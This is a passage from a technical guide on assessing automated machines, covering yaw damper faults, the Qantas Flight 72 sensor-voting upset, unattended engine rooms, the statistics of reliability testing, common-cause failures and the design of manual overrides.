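A low limit reduces the harm a faulty damper can do, but it also restricts how much a working damper can correct. With the rule d = 0.8r and a limit of 3 degrees, the rudder reaches its stop at a yaw rate of 3.75 degrees per second, and a faster swing gets no more correction. The limit also makes the washout filter more important, because without it the steady turn would use up 2.4 of the 3 degrees, leaving only 0.6 degrees to counter a gust that pushed the nose further in the same direction.

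The pilot can also turn the damper off, which US certification rules treat as part of the design. Section 25.672 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules for large aeroplanes, *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (1970), sets out what must happen when such a system fails. The section applies when an aircraft needs the automatic system to meet the required flight characteristics.

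If a failure could be unsafe when the pilot doesn't know about it, the aircraft must give a clear warning "without requiring his attention". The pilot must be able to counter certain failures without exceptional skill or strength, either by turning off the system or the failed part, or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. After any single failure, the aircraft must remain safely controllable, even if the failure happens at the worst speed or altitude within its approved limits. It must also remain manoeuvrable within a practical range of conditions described in the flight manual, and stable enough to continue the flight and land.

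The equivalent rule for large helicopters, section 29.672 of the US federal regulations (*Stability augmentation, automatic, and power-operated systems*, eCFR, 1984), is slightly stricter. It requires that the pilot be able both to override the failure with the flight controls and to deactivate the failed system, while the aeroplane rule accepts either.

The phrase about attention means that the pilot has to respond to a warning that the damper has failed, but doesn't have to monitor it. A weaker rule might have required him to monitor it. Both rules assume that a pilot is there to receive the warning, so a designer who removes the pilot has to give the machine its own way to detect and counter the failure.

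Section 25.672 also has a gap, because it applies to systems that an aircraft needs, and a system it doesn't need can still do harm when it malfunctions. The 737 met the requirements on Dutch roll without its damper, so Boeing gave the damper only a single channel, with no duplicate.

### A yaw damper that drove the oscillation

On 22 October 1995, two British Airways pilots took a 737 from Gatwick on a test flight after heavy maintenance. At 20,000 feet and about 290 knots, the aircraft began to yaw and roll. It banked about 15 degrees each way, with sideways accelerations of about half that of gravity. The commander recalled turning off the yaw damper, as Boeing's procedure required, but the motion continued for about seven minutes. It stopped only after the crew had descended and slowed towards 250 knots.

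The AAIB traced the fault to an electrical connector on the damper's control unit, where fluid had seeped in and left conductive paths between pins that should have been separate. One path weakened the gyro's signal, so the aircraft behaved as if the damper were off. Another let the signal bypass the stage that reversed its sign, so the rudder pushed with the swing instead of against it. Investigators reproduced the motion in Boeing's engineering simulator by connecting the same pins.

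In the invented model, reversing the sign of the damper's rule makes the swings double in size about every 6.3 seconds until the rudder reaches its limit. Both rank tests still pass, because they cover the sensor and the actuator but not how the two are connected.

The model also shows why a limit of 3 degrees gave less protection than it might seem to. If the rudder sticks at 3 degrees, the model aircraft settles at about 1.6 degrees of sideslip. If the rudder moves 3 degrees each way in time with the Dutch roll, the sideslip swings by roughly 10 degrees each way, because each movement adds to the oscillation. An assessor checking an authority limit should therefore ask what happens with the worst timing as well as with the largest movement.

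The AAIB could not prove why the motion continued after the commander turned the damper off. Two further stray electrical paths in the same connector could have kept the damper running, but only if the off switch also had a poor connection to earth. In one test, a film of salty water between bare copper wires helped to keep a damper engaged for about 10 minutes. But on replicas of the connector, the longest engagement was 28 seconds, and the pins were more damaged than those on the aircraft. Boeing had never considered that the damper might stay active with its switch off. The flight recorder could not show whether this had happened, because it recorded neither the damper's engagement nor the rudder's position. The rudder pedals would not have shown it either, because they do not move with the damper.

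The control unit had run for 17 years and about 34,000 hours without a recorded defect. Its built-in test had found nothing wrong during the maintenance, but a self-test can check only for the faults its designers thought of.

The incident on the Avro RJ85 involved a stuck actuator. As the aircraft taxied at London City Airport in October 2001 with 65 passengers, a light showed that the yaw damper had failed. The aircraft's rules allowed it to fly without a damper below 240 knots, so the crew took off. The aircraft then continually tended to roll to the right, and the crew diverted to Stansted.

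When the damper system detects a fault, a brake locks its actuator in whatever position it has reached. The AAIB had no flight recorder data, but its most likely explanation is that the actuator locked with the rudder 2 or 3 degrees to the right. The pilots also found the pedals restricted, probably because a separate part was out of adjustment. Locking the actuator stops a damper from driving an oscillation, but leaves a steady push that somebody has to correct. The warning light indicated the failure but not the rudder's position. An assessor should find out where an actuator stops when it fails, and whether the rest of the system can cope with it there.

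### False readings on Qantas Flight 72

The rank tests assume the sensor readings are true. Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, had three units measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. One unit sent false readings, and the flight control computers twice pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explains the sequence in *In-flight upset* (2011).

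The computers normally averaged the readings from units 1 and 2, and used unit 3 to help check them. If unit 1 or 2 disagreed sharply with the other units, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. That rule worked well for a single false spike. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down with two:

1. Unit 1 sent a false spike. The computers detected the disagreement and held the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
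2. After 1.2 seconds the computers accepted the next readings as valid. By then unit 1 was sending a second spike, of 50.6 degrees.
3. The computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 and got about 26 degrees, which would mean that the aircraft was about to stall.
4. Two protective functions moved the elevators by a combined 10 degrees to push the nose down.

The computers would have rejected the unit for the rest of the flight if a spike had lasted more than a second, but the false readings were also too short to trigger that check.

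Unit 3 was working throughout. A rule that always took the middle of the three readings would have used a value near 2.3 degrees and ignored the spikes, although it would fail if two units went wrong in the same way. The Boeing 737 MAX had a control function that could act on a single angle-of-attack sensor, whereas the A330's problem was how its computers combined readings from three. Assessors of a machine with redundant sensors should ask to see the rule for choosing between them, and test it with errors that come and go as well as errors that persist.

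After the first pitch-down, an internal check found a disagreement in the computer in charge, and another computer took over. The second computer used the same method on the same data and pushed the nose down again less than three minutes later.

The pilots could not correct the movement while it was happening, because their sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first event and 2.8 seconds in the second. Airbus had limited the protective functions near the ground, where a sudden dive would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, one of them acted only if a high reading lasted at least two seconds, which was longer than any spike the system could fail to reject. The other worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse than this accident.

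The ATSB never established what triggered the false readings. The unit had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, and it sent the result as valid data. Its built-in tests did not check for this kind of error. The combination was known to have occurred only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus changed its method for handling the readings, and the maker of the unit improved its tests.

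### Unattended ship engine rooms

A machine can also detect a problem correctly but be unable to fix it. For decades, merchant ships have operated with nobody in the engine room. Classification societies, which certify ships, allow a suitable engine room to run unattended for up to 24 hours. *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels* examines what would have to change for a naval vessel to run for 30 days or more with nobody aboard. Its author, Roa, manages the engineering of such control systems at Naval Sea Systems Command, which develops and buys ships for the US Navy.

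In an ordinary unattended engine room, the automation starts a standby pump when one fails, transfers fuel between tanks, and matches electricity supply to demand. It slows or stops the engines if continuing would damage them. But Roa lists many jobs that still need people, including routine maintenance, resetting controllers after a shutdown, restarting machinery after a breakdown, and opening and closing valves to direct fluids through the pipes. The engineers can leave the room because they remain on the ship, ready to respond to alarms.

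A system may be able to sense a clogged strainer but not clear it. Strainers keep debris out of the seawater that cools the engines. As one clogs, the pressure difference across it rises, which a sensor can easily detect. The control system can then warn the crew or shut the engine down before it overheats, but unless the strainer has a motor to clean or replace it, someone has to do it by hand. Without that motor, the blockage is, in Kalman's terms, a state that no actuator affects. Its row in the controllability matrix contains only zeros, so the system fails the test however good its sensors are.

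Designers can add the missing actuator. Roa suggests self-cleaning strainers and powered valves that the control system can set. Designers can also make the equipment reliable enough to need no maintenance until the ship returns, or add spare machinery that the ship can switch to automatically. With a vibration sensor, for instance, the control system could switch to a standby pump before a bearing fails. This keeps the function running without repairs, but only until the spares run out.

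A machine that seems to lack only an actuator may also lack sensors. A motor could press the reset button on a stopped pump, but an engineer would first find out why the pump stopped, and might notice a smell of burning or a puddle of oil that no sensor measures. Roa says an automatic system would have to establish that the problem was gone before it restarted the machine, and would probably need more sensors to do so. He also wants cameras and vibration or sound monitoring to replace the engineers who walk around looking and listening.

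Roa's paper sets out what designers need to build, but it does not show that a ship has run this way for a month. Even his plans put a crew aboard to start the machinery, enter and leave port, and refuel at sea. The 24-hour limit also shows why the written function should include a duration. Merchant ships have automated "Keep the engines running for a day, with engineers on call", but "Keep them running for a month with nobody aboard" needs a longer list of states and an actuator for nearly every one.

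### Checking each state

The assessor can now go through the decision-relevant state one item at a time, filling in four columns:

- **Sensor:** the instrument that measures the state, or the calculation that works it out from other readings. It has to work throughout the operating domain.
- **Independent check:** a second source that the same fault would not corrupt. Two readings that pass through one connector are not independent.
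- **Actuator:** the part that can correct the state, with its authority and the position it takes if it fails.
- **Response time:** the time from a change in the state to an effective correction, compared with the time before harm occurs.

The table applies this to the 737's yaw damper as it was in 1995 and to a conventional ship's engine room.

| State | Sensor | Independent check | Actuator | Response time |
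|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737: yaw rate | Rate gyro | None in the damper; the pilots feel the motion | Rudder, up to 3 degrees | Well under a quarter of a three-second cycle |
| 737: pilot's intended turn | None; the filter treats slow yawing as intended | The pilot | Damper's off switch | Before the damper interferes with a manoeuvre |
| 737: whether the damper is really off | Warning light | A small indicator of damper activity, if its signal is separate | Valve that cuts off the actuator's hydraulic power | Before the swings become dangerous |
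| Ship: blocked strainer | Pressure difference | Engine temperature | None, unless the strainer cleans itself; otherwise an engineer | Before the engine overheats |
| Ship: whether it is safe to restart a pump | Often incomplete | An engineer's inspection | Reset control, often manual | Before the ship needs the pump again |

If a sensor cell is empty, the machine is acting on an assumption, as in spacecraft life support where water-quality sensors are missing. The assessor should write down the assumption and ask what happens when it is false. An empty actuator cell may be acceptable if the machine can reach a safe state and wait for help. If a person's name is in any cell, the function still depends on that person, and the response time has to include how long they take to notice, arrive and work out what is wrong.

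## Testing reliability, including in unforeseen situations

A machine with every sensor and actuator it needs can still break down, and the assessor has to find out how often. Engineers usually express this as a failure rate, λ, in failures per hour. If the rate is constant, the probability that the machine runs for t hours without failing is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

A machine that fails on average once per 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour) has a 99% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure and a 92% chance of running for a year without one. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens when it fails.

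### Setting a target from the harm

Civil aviation has a well-developed method for testing reliability. The FAA's guidance on large aeroplane systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), classifies failures by their effects and sets a maximum acceptable rate for each class.

| Class | Effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
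| Major | Significantly smaller margins; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA has harmonised these terms with those of its European counterpart, EASA. According to the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024), the European limit for catastrophic failures is also 10⁻⁹.

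That limit began as a rough estimate for Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. EASA plans to use the same figure for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

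An assessor in another field can use the same reasoning with different numbers. Suppose the owner of 500 machines that run day and night will accept one serious injury in ten years. Together, the machines will run for about 44 million hours in that time. If ten different failures could each cause such an injury, each can be allowed to happen about once in 440 million hours, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour.

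The FAA does not accept a calculated failure rate on its own. It does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and a rate below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* likewise requires designers of flight controls to consider every single failure, even one they have shown to be extremely improbable.

The aviation scale also assumes a crew. Designers may count the pilots' response when they classify a failure, if the pilots can notice it and act in time. A failure that is "major" with pilots aboard could be catastrophic without them, which would make the target 10,000 times stricter. The assessor therefore has to classify each failure again, assuming that no human will respond.

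*On the reliability of process plants and instrumentation systems* (Rasmussen, 1968) separates failures that cause a fixed loss each time from those whose losses grow while they last. For the second kind, the total time in the failed state matters more than the number of failures, so the failure rate is not always the right measure. A ventilation fan that stops for a minute every week may do no harm, while one that stops for a day once in ten years may kill someone. The target for such a function should limit how long a failure lasts as well as how often it happens.

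### What a failure-free run proves

Suppose a team runs a machine for T hours and it never fails. If the true failure rate were λ, the probability of such a run would be e^(−λT). The team can rule out rates that would have made the result unlikely, and by convention "unlikely" means less than 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

After T failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. Hours on identical machines add up, so a team can shorten the test by running many machines at once.

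| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours required | Time with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

A long service record is often weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The yaw damper unit that drove the British Airways 737's oscillation had run for about 34,000 hours without a recorded defect. By this formula, such a record cannot rule out a failure every 11,000 hours or so. Even if a system ran for 28 million hours without failing, which is the ATSB's count of the total hours flown by the A330 and A340 fleets, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

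The formula holds only if the failure rate is constant, the trial resembles the real operating domain, someone detects every failure, and the machine stays the same throughout. The failure rate isn't constant if, for example, a bearing wears out in its third year. A trial of 100 machines for 125 days provides no evidence about that wear, because no machine has run for more than 3,000 hours.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

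In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether any statistical method could confirm software failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Software fails when an input triggers a fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out. But because the inputs are unpredictable, the failures are spread over time much as hardware failures are, and the same mathematics applies. If a flight computer has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, a team testing ten of them at once would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure.

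Butler and Finelli then examined the possible short cuts, one of which is a reliability growth model. A team tests a program until it fails, corrects the fault and starts again, then uses the trend to predict how reliable the corrected program will be. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. The flight computer would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. On the most favourable assumption, that the trend continues unchanged, the team would have to find and correct 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

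Faster testing helps in one unusual case. The expected test time is

(test time per input × inputs per hour × hours of use) / allowed probability of failure

A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing at normal speed. A system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real-time systems could be tested this quickly, because slow systems usually do more computing per input and someone has to check each answer. Still, an assessor should ask about accelerated tests for a function such as reordering supplies once a day. The value of the result then depends on how well the simulated inputs match real ones.

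In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London similarly concluded that testing, growth models, the structure of the system and good engineering practice could not confirm ultra-high reliability in complex software, even in combination. As a rule of thumb, they wrote, if we know only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

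Later work has tried to shorten the test by giving credit for other evidence, such as a careful design process. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results, but normally the assessor must first say how likely every possible failure rate is. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for less. The assessor might say only that there is a 90% chance that the rate is 10⁻⁷ or lower. The method then takes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement: a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ and a 10% chance that it is just above the target. If the target is 10⁻⁵, the confidence after T failure-free hours is

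0.9e^(−10⁻⁷T) / (0.9e^(−10⁻⁷T) + 0.1e^(−10⁻⁵T))

This reaches 95% after about 75,000 hours, a quarter of the time testing alone would take. For a target of 10⁻⁹, with a 90% belief that the rate is 10⁻¹¹ or lower, the team would still need about 750 million hours. An assessor who began 95% sure would need no test. The initial belief is what shortens the testing, so a sceptical reader should examine that belief.

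Regulators have mostly stopped asking for a measured failure rate for software. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, and relies instead on "development assurance": systematic checks of the requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. These checks reduce errors but do not show how many remain. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, however, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

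With a hundred machines and several months, a team can use trials to support a claim of around 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. For a much stricter claim, the assessor should look for a design simple enough to analyse, or for a safe state or independent backup that makes the failure less harmful.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers can reach strict targets for hardware by combining unreliable parts. Suppose either of two channels can do the whole job, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in a given hour is

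10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. These common-cause failures happen with probability

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶

The pair is then about 500 times less reliable than the first calculation suggested. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Shared causes would matter as little as independent failures only if they accounted for just one channel failure in 10,000. An assessor should therefore spend more time checking the 5% share of failures attributed to shared causes than the 10⁻⁴ failure probability of each channel.

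The FAA's examples of shared causes include fluid contamination, local fires, power loss, maintenance mistakes, and a sensor that supplies several systems. Software is another, as on Qantas Flight 72, where the second computer applied the same method to the same false data. The FAA's rules count multiple failures as one unless the designer can show that they are independent. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler) adds that accurate analysis is practical only if few components interact, and only in simple ways.

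The first calculation also assumes that somebody repairs a broken channel at once. A standby pump might fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, with the failure revealed only by a test every 1,000 hours. On average, it would have a 5% chance of being broken when the main pump stops. The pair would then fail at 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, as often as with the shared causes, even if the two pumps had nothing in common. For hidden failures that could contribute to a catastrophe, the FAA suggests keeping the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1/1000. For this pump, that means a check every ten hours.

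Rasmussen warned that duplication can reduce reliability. If each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and nothing is repaired, a system that needs two of its three channels to agree lasts 8,300 hours on average, while a single channel lasts 10,000. The three-channel system has a shorter mean life because a first failure tends to come sooner among three channels, and the system cannot survive a second.

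Some designers try to protect against software faults by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority answer. If each of three versions gave a wrong answer once in a million runs, independently, at least two would be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. But programmers can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

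A team cannot determine whether versions fail independently by waiting for joint failures. Suppose one version fails every 100,000 hours, and two fail together every ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure. A team that took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

### Automating the response to failures

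A backup helps only if something detects the failure and switches to the backup, so designers often add a second machine to monitor the first. In a 1968 report for the Danish Atomic Energy Commission about process plants, such as chemical works and reactors, Rasmussen described the limits of this approach.

He distinguished such monitoring from ordinary control. A control loop can correct small errors, including gradual changes in many of its own parts, but it cannot correct a broken connection and may then drive the plant to an extreme. A monitoring system acts only when a reading passes a limit, and it cannot undo a response that turns out to be wrong.

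Rasmussen thought designers could automate a safety response if the plant had a state that was safe whatever had happened, and if a simple criterion could trigger the move to that state. An example is an emergency stop that acts when a temperature passes a fixed limit. Engineers can calculate the reliability of such a system from its parts, and they have to, because the required failure rate is too low to confirm by testing in a reasonable time.

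He judged such a system by how often it stops the plant needlessly and by its "dead time", the share of time when a fault would prevent it from acting. If a dangerous event happens every ten years and the dead time is 1%, the plant will be unprotected during such an event about once in 1,000 years.

Emergency stops are expensive, so owners also want milder responses, such as closing one valve. To automate these, the designer has to list the possible failures, work out how each would appear in the readings and choose an action. This makes the equipment more complicated, so it can fail in more ways and its reliability is harder to calculate. Adding automatic test equipment often doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to show that the test equipment is reliable. Rasmussen observed that designers usually left decisions about milder responses to an operator, although operators can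 be slow and may mistake a rare, serious failure for several familiar ones.

NASA's *Automated Maintenance for Complex Hybrid Systems* (1975) recommends automatic recovery wherever people could not correct a failure in time to prevent an unacceptable result. But it also requires procedures that can detect every failure, and designers can write these only for failures somebody has thought of. The arguments for automation and for human control therefore conflict most over fast failures with no safe state, where a person is too slow and the automatic procedures may not cover the failure. Computers are far more powerful now, but that alone does not ensure that designers have anticipated every failure.

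### Situations nobody specified

A machine can also do harm when every part works. The automation worked as designed in the Indian Airlines A320 that crashed at Bangalore, and it may also work as designed in a driverless taxi that enters a flooded road. Component failure rates don't measure this risk, because no component has failed. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) similarly points out that a program that must plan a response before a deadline may fail even after programmers have removed every bug. The paper therefore defines reliability as the probability that the system plans and carries out a suitable response in time.

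Nobody can list the situations that nobody has thought of, but it is possible to estimate how often they will occur. Alan Turing devised a method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Someone sorts a log of past events into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

share of future events of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total events

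If a log of 10,000 events contains 120 kinds that appear only once, about 1.2% of future events (120 / 10,000) will be of a kind not in the log. We can see why by treating each event in turn as a new one and checking whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. For exactly 120 events, it does not.

The estimate limits how often the machine can respond harmfully to unseen events. Suppose it meets one event an hour and must do harm less than once in 100,000 hours. With 0.012 unseen events an hour, it must respond harmfully to fewer than one in 1,200 of them, even if it handles every familiar event perfectly. Stopping and calling for help may be enough to meet that limit on a factory floor, but not when the machine is blocking an ambulance.

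The estimate rests on assumptions that an assessor should check:

- **The future resembles the past.** A log from one city or season is a poor guide to another.
- **Events are independent.** A power cut that stops 1,000 cars is one surprise, but a log could record it as 1,000 events of one familiar kind.
- **People sort events consistently.** "Animal on the road" may be one kind or fifty, and a finer division usually produces more kinds seen once. The categories should separate events that require different actions.
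- **The log is complete.** If staff resolve strange events without recording them, the estimate will be too low.

The result is also only a share of events. It does not show how many unseen kinds remain or how dangerous they are, and a very rare kind could be the most dangerous.

### Evidence about the unforeseen

Engineers can test the machine's response to a fault without knowing what would cause the fault. In fault injection, they deliberately cut a wire, freeze a reading or send a false signal. They could have tested how Flight 72's computers would respond to two false angle-of-attack spikes 1.2 seconds apart without knowing what would produce them. They could also have reversed the yaw damper's signal without foreseeing fluid in a connector. The FAA gives another example worth testing, an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting a fault.

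The 3/T formula works here too. If engineers inject 300 randomly chosen faults and the machine handles all of them safely, the 95% upper bound on the share it would mishandle is about 1%. This bound applies only to the set of faults they sampled from. As with the list of disturbances, someone other than the designers should help choose that set.

Stress tests take the machine beyond its operating domain, with more heat, dirt, vibration or work than anyone expects, to find out where it fails and whether it does so gradually, with a warning, or suddenly. Engineers should also combine stresses, because a machine that can handle heat or a weak power supply alone may fail when it faces both. If many machines depend on the same staff or network, the test should make them all send requests for help at once.

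Some surprises appear only in real use, so a cautious operator releases the machine in stages. Suppose ten machines run continuously for 30 days without a failure. Those 7,200 hours put the upper bound on the failure rate at one per 2,400 hours. If the operator then releases 100 machines, they could still average one failure a day. The next stage therefore needs people or a safe state to limit the harm until the record is long enough to justify relying on the machines more.

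The operator should decide before each stage what would end it. One serious harm may be enough. The operator can permit some less serious failures, but then has to plan a longer test. If the plan allows one failure, the 95% bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/T, so a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour requires about 474,000 hours, instead of 300,000 with no failures.

Changing the plan after a failure weakens the result. Suppose a team plans for 300,000 failure-free hours, has one failure and then extends the test to 474,000 hours. A machine whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour has about a 7.6% chance of passing either the original test or the extended one, though the team meant to limit that chance to 5%. Each further extension increases it. A written rule also prevents people who want the machine to succeed from explaining each failure away.

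The FAA allows a related approach for new systems with little data. The designer starts with cautious assumptions, such as frequent inspections, and can relax them when service records justify it.

### How reliability claims mislead

A machine's average failure rate depends on how often it meets hard conditions. For example, a machine might fail once in 100,000 hours in clear weather and once in 100 hours in snow. If it spends one hour in 1,000 in snow, it will fail about once in 50,000 hours overall. Where it snows a tenth of the time, the same machine will fail about once in 1,000 hours.

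A developer can also lower its disengagement rate by choosing the route, time of day or weather. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) criticises California's use of the rate for this reason. The assessor should apply the 3/T formula to each important condition separately. In the example, 300,000 failure-free hours would include only 300 hours of snow, enough to show a rate of no more than one failure in 100 hours in snow. For failures that matter only in certain phases of flight, the FAA likewise requires designers to meet the limit in the relevant phase rather than average the risk over the whole flight.

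Human help can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a fleet runs for 300,000 hours without a failure, but its staff step in 40 times. If half of those events would otherwise have become failures, the machine's own rate is about one in 15,000 hours, nearly seven times the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour that the record seemed to meet. An assessor should count each rescue as a failure unless a simulation or replay gives good evidence that the machine would have recovered. The same problem arises when a designer moves a system from a crewed vehicle to an uncrewed one. The FAA lets designers count on reasonable actions by pilots and mechanics, and considers it infeasible to quantify their errors, so the original safety case may rely on people who are absent from the new operation.

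Evidence can also go out of date when the software changes. A fleet of 100 machines accumulates about 73,000 hours in a month. If the company releases a new version every month, the fleet can establish a bound of only about 4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for each version, however many years it has run. To keep using older evidence, the company has to show that the change could not have affected the function. The FAA requires at least an assessment of how each modification affects the existing safety analysis, and a designer who relies on a similar system's record has to identify the differences and explain why the record still applies.

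Evidence that software is reliable may not hold in a new setting, even if the software is unchanged. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, used navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and one value became too large for the space the program reserved for it. The backup navigation unit shut down, and the main unit, which ran the same program, failed in the same way a fraction of a second later. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, and nobody had tested the unit with the new rocket's trajectory.

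## Designing the manual override

A subsystem that passes all three tests will still fail occasionally. If 1,000 machines run day and night, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, there will be about 88 failures a year. The conditions can also change, as they did when Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's software. A manual override gives people a way to stop, replace or correct the automatic function in either case. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of its human factors standard, lists a manual override among the minimum requirements for an automated system.

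An override is graceful if the person learns of the failure, can take over with one action, receives a stable system, and can return control later. If any of these is missing, the override can leave the person worse off than before.

### Taking over and handing back

McDaniel's paper on fighter cockpits contains 16 rules for automation, and about half of them concern overrides. The pilot must be able to check the status of any function (rule 2), and a function that fails must cue the pilot to take control (rule 16). NASA's (2023) technical requirements for crewed spacecraft also cover problems short of a breakdown. The spacecraft must announce faults in critical systems, and NASA defines a fault as any undesired state, including a software anomaly.

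McDaniel wants the pilot to be able to override, disable or disconnect every automatic function (rule 1). Any manual override must be available continuously, and a single action must activate the override if the function is critical (rule 12). The yaw damper's off button meets that standard, but a command three menus deep on a touchscreen does not. McDaniel complained in 1988 that new cockpits made pilots step through menus while faster aircraft gave them less time.

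An override must also give the person real control. Under NASA's standard, a crew limited to the choices offered by the automatic guidance does not have manual control of the spacecraft. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the guidance and command the flight control system directly.

After a manual override, the function must hold a safe or neutral state until the pilot's first input (rule 15). Rule 16 requires the same after a failure. Otherwise, the aircraft could go out of control before the pilot takes the stick.

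Returning control to the machine has its own hazards. In a badly designed PID controller, the second term keeps adding up the error while a person is in charge. Suppose a driver takes over from cruise control and spends five minutes at 10 km/h below the set speed. The sum reaches 10 × 300 = 3,000. If Ki is 0.05% of full throttle per unit, the controller will demand 150% of full throttle when the driver turns it back on. Engineers avoid this by resetting the sum at the moment of return, so that the machine's first command equals the person's last one:

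Ki · ∫ e(t) dt = u(person) − Kp · e(t) − Kd · de(t)/dt

The car then speeds up gradually from where the driver left it.

People can also forget that they have taken over. McDaniel describes the crash of a B-1A bomber whose fuel-transfer system, which kept the aircraft balanced, was in manual mode. The pilot had forgotten this, and the cockpit did not make it clear enough. When the wings moved forward, the centre of gravity was too far back. Automatic stabilisation hid the worsening handling until the crew could no longer recover the aircraft, and one crew member died. Rule 8 therefore requires a display that shows when a function is in manual mode.

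### Choosing a safe state

The parts that still work after a failure must be able to bring the system to a safe state, which may stay safe only for a limited time. A freezer that switches itself off is safe for the few hours before the food thaws. An aircraft in steady, level flight is safe until it hits a mountain or runs out of fuel. Some functions can never stop. A medical ventilator, for instance, has to fall back to a simpler way of supporting the patient's breathing.

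The easiest design is to freeze every actuator where it is. This is safe only if the actuator was in a harmless position, and on the Avro RJ85 freezing probably locked the rudder to one side. Designers can use a spring or a backup motor to return the part to its centre, but they have to show that this will work after the same failure.

NASA's *HR-39*, a guidance page on one of these requirements, extends the idea to cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated, or the radio link to Earth fails. Critical functions must then enter a safe state automatically, so the process cannot depend on an operator closing a valve, for example.

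### The time budget

A person can serve as the backup only if

time to harm > time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act

The time available for a manual override is measured from when the fault begins, which may be long before an alarm sounds. NASA calls the time between a fault and its effect the "time to effect" and asks for an analysis of it as part of the safety evidence.

A ship's engineer can often take over in time. In a hypothetical example, the automatic pump that refills an engine's fuel tank stops overnight, just after filling it. The tank holds four hours of fuel, and an alarm sounds when half is gone. The engineer takes 10 minutes to wake up and reach the engine room, 20 to find the cause and 10 to start another pump by hand. Detection takes 120 minutes and the response takes 40, so the second pump starts with 80 minutes of fuel left. If the alarm is broken, however, the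 engineer won't learn of the failure until the engine stops.

A fighter pilot in a steep dive has much less time. At 650 knots and 50 degrees nose-down, an aircraft loses about 840 feet of height per second. Pulling out at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, uses up roughly another 3,200 feet. A pilot who is 6,000 feet above the ground therefore has

(6,000 − 3,200) / 840 ≈ 3.3 seconds

before it is too late to start. By McDaniel's estimates, a pilot who is watching closely will react in time, but one who is busy with a target may not. A pilot who has blacked out from the force of a turn can be helpless for 20 seconds or more, and then only a machine can act in time.

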